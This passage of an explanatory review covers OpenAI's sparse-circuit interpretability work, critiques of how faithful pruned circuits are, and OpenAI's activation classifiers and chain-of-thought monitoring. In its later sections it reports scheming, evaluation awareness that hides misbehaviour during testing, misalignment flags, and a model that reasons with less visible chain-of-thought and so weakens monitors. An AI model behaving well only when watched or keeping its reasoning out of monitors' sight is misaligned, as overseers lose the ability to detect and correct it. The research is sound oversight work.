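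To prevent this, Drori used the original model's scaling factors in the pruned one. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They generalized better to same-gender prompts in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one. The second result surprised Drori, who thought unlucky pruning settings might explain it. OpenAI's models contain a similar normalization step, so the same problem could affect their circuits, though this experiment doesn't show whether it does.

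### How much of the criticism applies to OpenAI's circuits

Drori's models were smaller than OpenAI's, processed stories instead of Python, and were tested on different tasks. Drori's pruning also set ablated nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI used mean ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value. In Drori's experiments, zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits. With mean ablation, even matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes.

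Drori chose zero ablation because it improved the tradeoff between circuit size and loss, but later wrote that mean ablation might have produced more faithful circuits. A commenter on the post reported that zero ablation had generally led to larger circuits in their group's experiments. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) had already found that scores for three published circuits were highly sensitive to such choices. "Mean ablation" is also ambiguous, because the average can be taken over general text, as in OpenAI's work, or over prompts for the task.

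The criticism applies most directly to OpenAI's comparison of circuit sizes, which relies on circuits that a program pruned for 20 tasks. If some of them are unfaithful, the 16-fold difference partly measures how easily the program can build a working circuit from a sparse model's parts. The three circuits that people examined have more support. The researchers tested the string circuit's constant query in the full model and used the bracket circuit to predict the full model's mistakes. The variable circuit has the least evidence of this kind.

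Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but does not conclude that sparse training is a bad idea. Drori proposes finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

Finding such a measure is difficult. Drori tried ranking nodes by how much the loss rose when each was ablated, then counting how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored badly. But many of the missing nodes had activations that were hard to interpret and may only have kept other activations in their normal range, so Drori was not convinced that a faithful circuit has to include them.

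### Causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues had acknowledged before the replication that mean ablation is an imperfect test. They wrote that full confidence would require some version of causal scrubbing, a method that Chan and colleagues published in 2022. It tests two claims that an explanation makes:

- **Nodes with the same meaning are interchangeable.** If a node represents only whether a string opened with a double quote, its value on one double-quoted string should work just as well on any other.
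- **Nodes outside the circuit don't matter.** Researchers should be able to give each of them any value it takes on ordinary text, not just its average.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes the usual score, which compares the model's loss after these replacements with its original loss. The loss should rise less when the explanation is more accurate. The post tests this on artificial computations whose correct explanation is known, such as summing a list of numbers.

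OpenAI's circuits do not fully pass these tests. For the first claim, the researchers replaced every node's activation with one of two values, depending on whether it was above or below a threshold. This often worked, but the results were noisy. The depth node in the bracket circuit needs at least three values, one each for text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list. Reducing the number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but generally made this replacement work less well. For the second claim, early experiments found that a test using random ordinary values was much harder to pass than one using mean ablation.

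They still defended mean ablation, arguing that an unusual combination of average values should harm the model more often than it helps, so the test should tend to make circuits look worse than they are. This is reasonable for an arbitrary set of ablated nodes. But the pruning program tries many sets and keeps those that help, as Drori's nonsense task demonstrates, at least for zero ablation.

Gao and colleagues also had a reason not to use activation patching, which replaces a node's activation with its value on a paired prompt. In one version of the variable task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. The nodes that copy the name have the same value on both prompts, so patching them changes nothing and they wrongly appear irrelevant. Mean ablation removes the name, which shows that the model's performance depends on these nodes.

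Drori thought that causal scrubbing was on the right track but might be too strict.

### Random and adversarial ablation

Another commenter on Drori's post, who works on splitting a model's weights into parts, attributed the failures to cancellation. If one node raises an answer's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, they have no net effect in the full model. But pruning can keep the first and ablate the second, leaving a circuit that gives an answer the full model would not have given.

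The proposed solution is to ablate only some of the nodes outside the circuit at a time. The random version ablates a different random subset each time, so the node that contributes −3 is sometimes present and the circuit fails. In the adversarial version, a second program looks for the subset whose ablation raises the loss most, so it would leave the −3 node in place every time. A circuit passes only if it works no matter which outside nodes are ablated. The commenter thought this would also prevent the problem with normalization.

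An adversary with complete freedom could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit. The commenter's group therefore makes it choose one subset for a whole batch of texts instead of a new one for each text.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, several of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, use an adversary to train a decomposition of a model's weights. They decomposed 28 million of the about 67 million parameters in a language model. This shows that adversarial ablation can work beyond toy examples, but the model is dense, so the result doesn't settle whether OpenAI's sparse circuits would pass an adversarial ablation test.

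### Testing weights without choosing a circuit

The July 2026 study by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoids the pruning problem by removing one weight at a time from the full model, so a program cannot choose a large set of ablations to produce a desired answer. With this method, however, a weight may appear unimportant if another can compensate for its removal.

The share of nonzero weights in OpenAI's model that passed depends heavily on the standard. It was 15% in the strictest test and about 35% when the researchers checked each description on a single new sample of text. The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17 to 35% for the sparse models and 5 to 9% for the dense ones. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the sparse models still had higher rates than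 the dense ones.

The scores were also more stable for sparse models. When the researchers changed the test text, around 85 to 90% of the variation in scores between weights remained for the sparse models, compared with 47% for Pythia-70m, the ordinary dense model. Much of the apparent difference between Pythia's interpretable and uninterpretable weights was therefore due to the particular text sampled.

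One of the weights the researchers examined, part of a string-closing circuit in OpenAI's model, makes a closing quote less likely while the string is still open. When descriptions could refer only to the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. When descriptions could also refer to the previous eight tokens, the best score rose to 0.83, above the 0.75 needed to pass. Some weights that failed may likewise have a simple function that the researchers' short Python programs can't express.

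Another example is a neuron that responds to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and different ones matter for numbers with one, two or three digits. Calling it a number detector is correct but leaves out this difference. Most descriptions in the study were simpler, such as "checks whether the current token is *import* or *from*". These descriptions are evidence that many of the weights have understandable local roles, but they do not show how the weights combine into a longer computation such as tracking a variable.

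### A model with known units

Korznikov and colleagues built their *Sparse Transformer* of October 2026 as a testbed for interpretability methods. Only its activations are sparse, so it cannot directly confirm or refute OpenAI's results. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of OpenAI's team says the advantage of sparse weights is that they guarantee sparse interactions between units.

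In one experiment, the model gives *eat* a probability of 0.98 after the prompt *Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to*. A search program added neurons to a circuit until it reached 95% of that probability with all other neurons set to zero, which took 11 neurons. Some respond to words such as *for* and *something*, others to hunger or to names, and later ones promote verbs such as *eat*. Removing these 11 reduced the probability of *eat* to about a fifth, while removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect. Forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made *eat* less likely and unrelated verbs such as *spin* more likely.

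The researchers repeated the search on 15 more prompts. For 14 of them, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reach 95% of the original probability.

Zero is a more natural value here than in Drori's models, because almost all neurons in a layer are already zero on any given token. But the program still selects neurons because they preserve one answer to one prompt, so these circuits could also contain neurons that work differently in the full model. Testing the circuits on similar prompts, as Drori did with pairs of names, would help rule this out.

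The testbed is more informative about methods that look for hidden units, because each MLP's output is by construction a sum of at most 8 known directions. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct this output and a transcoder to predict it from the MLP's input. The average cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest learned one was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. The autoencoder did worse even though the activations had exactly the structure it assumes. Its reconstruction error was only 0.038, so a low error was a poor sign that it had found the units the model uses.

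OpenAI trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse MLPs with 8,192, in order to test the superposition hypothesis that had motivated its sparse training. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, verbs after *they*, the words *again* and *in*, and expressions of time. Compressing a sparse network can therefore produce the polysemantic neurons found in ordinary models, but neurons in models trained densely from the start may become polysemantic for other reasons.

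## What OpenAI uses interpretability for, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's sparse circuits, such as one that closes a string in a small Python model, explain little about the models it sells. When OpenAI announced them in November 2025, it compared mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a model's computations, with the simpler method of reading a reasoning model's chain of thought. It called chains of thought immediately useful because they seem to be informative about behavior such as deception, but considered it brittle to rely on them fully. It said mechanistic interpretability had so far been "less immediately useful" but could in principle explain behavior more completely and with fewer assumptions.

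OpenAI wanted interpretability to improve oversight and to give early warning of unsafe or strategically misaligned behavior. These aims resemble those of the Superalignment team, which OpenAI dissolved in 2024.

### Gao's case for full understanding

In December 2025 Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's papers on TopK autoencoders and sparse circuits, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that researchers should try to understand neural networks fully, even though less ambitious methods pay off sooner.

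One reason is that behavioral tests do little to distinguish an aligned model from one that is scheming, i.e. behaving well only until it can safely pursue other goals. Each further test adds only a little evidence. Gao compares such testing to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A debugger shows the program's state directly, and programmers who switch to one often find that several of their assumptions were wrong.

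Gao's other reason is that future AI systems will probably look very different from current ones. Researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting which changes would break it.

This second argument depends on small and large models sharing mechanisms. Gao hopes to build an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and to learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Patterns that recur in small models could also help researchers search larger ones more efficiently. If larger models mostly work differently, this knowledge will be much less useful, and OpenAI's bridge experiments provide only slight evidence either way.

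Gao also argues that the field can measure its progress without an exact definition of full understanding, and proposes two kinds of test:

- **Feature quality.** Researchers explain when each feature activates, predict its activations from the explanation, and run the model on the predictions. If the explanations are right, the model should perform as well as before. OpenAI's 2024 test of N2G explanations on GPT-2 Small was an early version of this.
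- **Circuit faithfulness.** Researchers apply causal scrubbing, or some successor to it, and check that the model's performance does not fall.

According to Gao, every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests researchers can think of, so they use weaker tests, such as mean ablation, and try to move to stronger ones. Gao sees this as healthy because it leaves a lot of room for measurable progress. But a score of zero doesn't show how close a method is to working.

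Stricter tests also create an incentive problem, because a paper that explains another simple circuit to a higher standard looks no more impressive than the previous one. Gao argues that the field should learn to value rigor more.

The sparse circuits are Gao's main evidence of progress. The Redwood researchers' circuit for indirect object identification contains about 1,700 attention channels and leaves the MLPs unexplained. Gao says OpenAI can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is loose, because Redwood studied an existing model and OpenAI trained new ones to be interpretable. Gao acknowledges this difference but guesses that OpenAI's techniques can be extended to existing models. Gao concedes that randomly selected neurons and connections in the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those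 in the chosen circuits.

### The pragmatic alternative

Neel Nanda, at Google DeepMind, has argued for a more pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose a safety problem, find a measurable task that can stand in for it (a proxy task), and keep whichever methods help. Barez and colleagues list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six orientations in the field.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the pragmatic position, gives an example from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% in an evaluation. This made the researchers suspicious, and they found that the model could detect that it was being tested. When they subtracted a direction for this evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to 8%. This work required one direction and a test, but not a complete account of the model.

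A commenter under Gao's essay doubted that full understanding is a coherent goal. If it means that a person can answer any question about the model, it is unattainable, because the model contains far more detail than a human mind can hold. Giving the person plenty of time for each question doesn't solve the problem, because to be certain of an answer they would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might invalidate it.

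Gao could settle for answers that are only much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but now thinks it is hard in practice because of self-repair, where backup heads take over from an ablated one, and negative heads, which push against the model's answer. The commenter also asked why anyone would call this weaker goal ambitious. They still wanted the field to pursue most of the research Gao listed, partly because it may carry over better to very different AI systems, and thought it plausible that the two of them hardly disagreed about what to do next.

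Another commenter defended the ambitious approach, arguing that pragmatic methods are limited because a signal of bad behavior becomes less reliable once developers train models against it. In the commenter's view, someone who understands the cause of the behavior could correct it directly, and a model may find that understanding harder to evade. The commenter thought the ambitious work might succeed with about ten years of effort, particularly if AI systems can do much of it.

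The objection is strongest on certainty, which Gao's tests don't require. They require that a model still work when its activations are replaced according to an explanation. A model could pass on all the text that researchers try and still contain something they missed, so the objection limits what a passing score would prove. A mathematician raised a related possibility in the comments, that every small region of a model's inputs might have a good explanation while no single explanation covers them all. That would be compatible with OpenAI's proposal to explain a frontier model only in a narrow set of important situations, but not with Gao's larger aim.

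When someone welcomed OpenAI and Google DeepMind pursuing complementary approaches, Gao replied that the essay was his personal opinion and not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team. The team's work mixes the two approaches. Its study of emergent misalignment started from a known misbehavior and found a possible warning sign in the persona latents, which is close to what the pragmatists recommend.

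### Probes and activation classifiers

The team had also studied monitoring directly in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (April 2025), which tests probes on a model's activations. Such a probe might estimate the probability that a message asks for something harmful.

The researchers compared ordinary probes with probes on autoencoder latents and with "prompted probing", in which the model first receives a description of the monitoring task. For example, if a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, the program might add the question "Is this person trying to cause harm?" and apply the probe to the activations that follow. By then the model has begun computing the answer, so the relevant information should be easier to read. According to the team's announcement of the paper, this combination did better than either probing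 or simply asking the model. It also needed little training data and generalized well, but the added question requires extra computation every time.

OpenAI now uses activations to monitor the models it has released. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model on 3 September 2026, describes activation classifiers that OpenAI first deployed with the earlier models GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. If the classifiers detect signs that the model may be about to write harmful content, the system pauses the visible text, and a separate check decides whether to block the answer or let it continue. OpenAI trains the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models, and it reserves this system for higher-risk uses. Activation classifiers also help select conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity for a reasoning model to review.

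This is the clearest public case of OpenAI using a model's internals in a product. It requires much less understanding of the model than the rest of the team's research, because engineers can train a classifier from examples of harmful and harmless conversations without knowing which features it responds to. OpenAI's description does not mention autoencoder latents. The classifiers are meant to catch misuse by people and do not test whether Astra itself has bad aims.

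For that question, OpenAI relied on Astra's behavior and its chain of thought. In the largest test, the company took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' past work, had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them, and ran a monitor over the results. Astra received 34 flags for serious misalignment and Sol 73. The chapters on alignment and monitorability report no experiments with probes, steering or autoencoder latents, and no measurement of the toxic persona latent. (In its biology tests, OpenAI uses "probes" to identify refusals, but does not say whether these read activations.)

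Such experiments might help with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Astra's chain of thought showed this awareness in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this excluded only tasks where a model put its suspicion into words. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such statements in half of its samples at Astra's highest reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

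Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 addressed this problem by intervening inside the model to suppress its awareness of being tested, then repeating the test. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly research digest, notes that interpretability audits first appeared in that model's system card, in September 2025. OpenAI may do something similar internally, but its alignment assessment of Astra a year later did not report any such work.

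### Why OpenAI reads written reasoning

Chains of thought have a practical advantage over activations because they are already in words, so another language model can read them immediately. With an autoencoder, someone first has to work out what the latents mean, and there may be millions of them.

A model's written reasoning should also matter because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in a row before it produces the next token. If a model has 100 layers and a problem takes 1,000 steps that depend on one another, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that standard architectures cannot carry out long sequences of reasoning any other way. A monitor should therefore be more useful for catching complicated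 plans than for catching misbehavior that takes little thought.

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes how the company tried to keep its models honest in their chain of thought. OpenAI rewards the result of the reasoning and tries not to grade the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. He says the company hid the chain of thought from users in o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly because making it public would have created pressure to make it presentable. A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

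OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. Bowen Baker, also an author of the sparse circuits work, says in the abstract of his talk *The Importance and Fragility of CoT Monitorability* that this monitoring has been highly effective at catching misbehavior during training and deployment. Both sources warn that the method may be fragile. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose endorsers include Sutskever and Schulman, recommends investing in the method alongside other safety methods.

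To track the risk, OpenAI built tests in which one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about it, such as whether a hint influenced the first model's answer. The score is the share of cases with the behavior that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. OpenAI has included such results in the system cards of several reasoning models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, and has released many of the tests for other developers to use.

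### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on these tests at most lengths of reasoning. It tended to write shorter, less informative chains of thought, and the gap narrowed when it wrote more. Monitors that saw only its actions did somewhat better than they had with Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

OpenAI takes this seriously because Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and can do more without writing anything. The UK AI Security Institute measured the second ability with competition math problems. Without a chain of thought, Astra could solve half of the problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, and it made no claim about how well the model can be monitored overall.

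OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that the worrying results came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra respects restrictions better than Sol does. The second claim is weaker than it looks because part of the evidence for it comes from monitors that read the chain of thought.

Astra uses a looped transformer, which can pass a token through the same layers more than once, allowing more computation between one written word and the next, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026). Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the idea further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over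 its chain of thought, and is still investigating what did.

In January, the Frontier Model Forum had advised developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning, other things being equal, until interpretability methods "can provide similar levels of insight". No method OpenAI has published comes close to providing that much insight into a frontier model.

### Activation monitoring as a possible supplement

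OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day as the system card, concludes that the results show the importance of auditing techniques "beyond examining the model's chain of thought". In the system card, OpenAI says it is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative. It also mentions confessions, a method of training a model to report its own misbehavior, and attempts to make chains of thought more informative again. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit, which it does not specify, unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations.

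Pachocki's essay appeared three days later. He calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training has worked, and says the company can rely on it less and less. He sees great value in combining it with activation monitoring, by training monitors with direct access to a network's internals. He expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

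Pachocki never uses the word interpretability. He comes closest when he compares studying models to neuroscience, saying that researchers can discover "little mechanisms" inside a model but can't describe its overall action in a way they fully understand. This is much less hopeful than Gao's essay, although Gao also allows that full understanding may be impossible. Pachocki wants developers to build safety cases for more capable systems, but does not say what part evidence from circuits or features should play in them.

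A trained monitor of the kind Pachocki describes could be useful long before anyone understands the model it monitors. But like a probe, it would need labeled examples, and there are few confirmed examples of models with hidden aims.

The interpretability team's public output in 2026 seems to have been small. Its best-known work that year is the conference versions of its 2025 papers on persona features and sparse circuits, and outsiders have produced much of the new evidence about both. On 24 November 2026 the front page of OpenAI's alignment blog featured Pachocki's essay and a method for finding useful data for safety evaluations.
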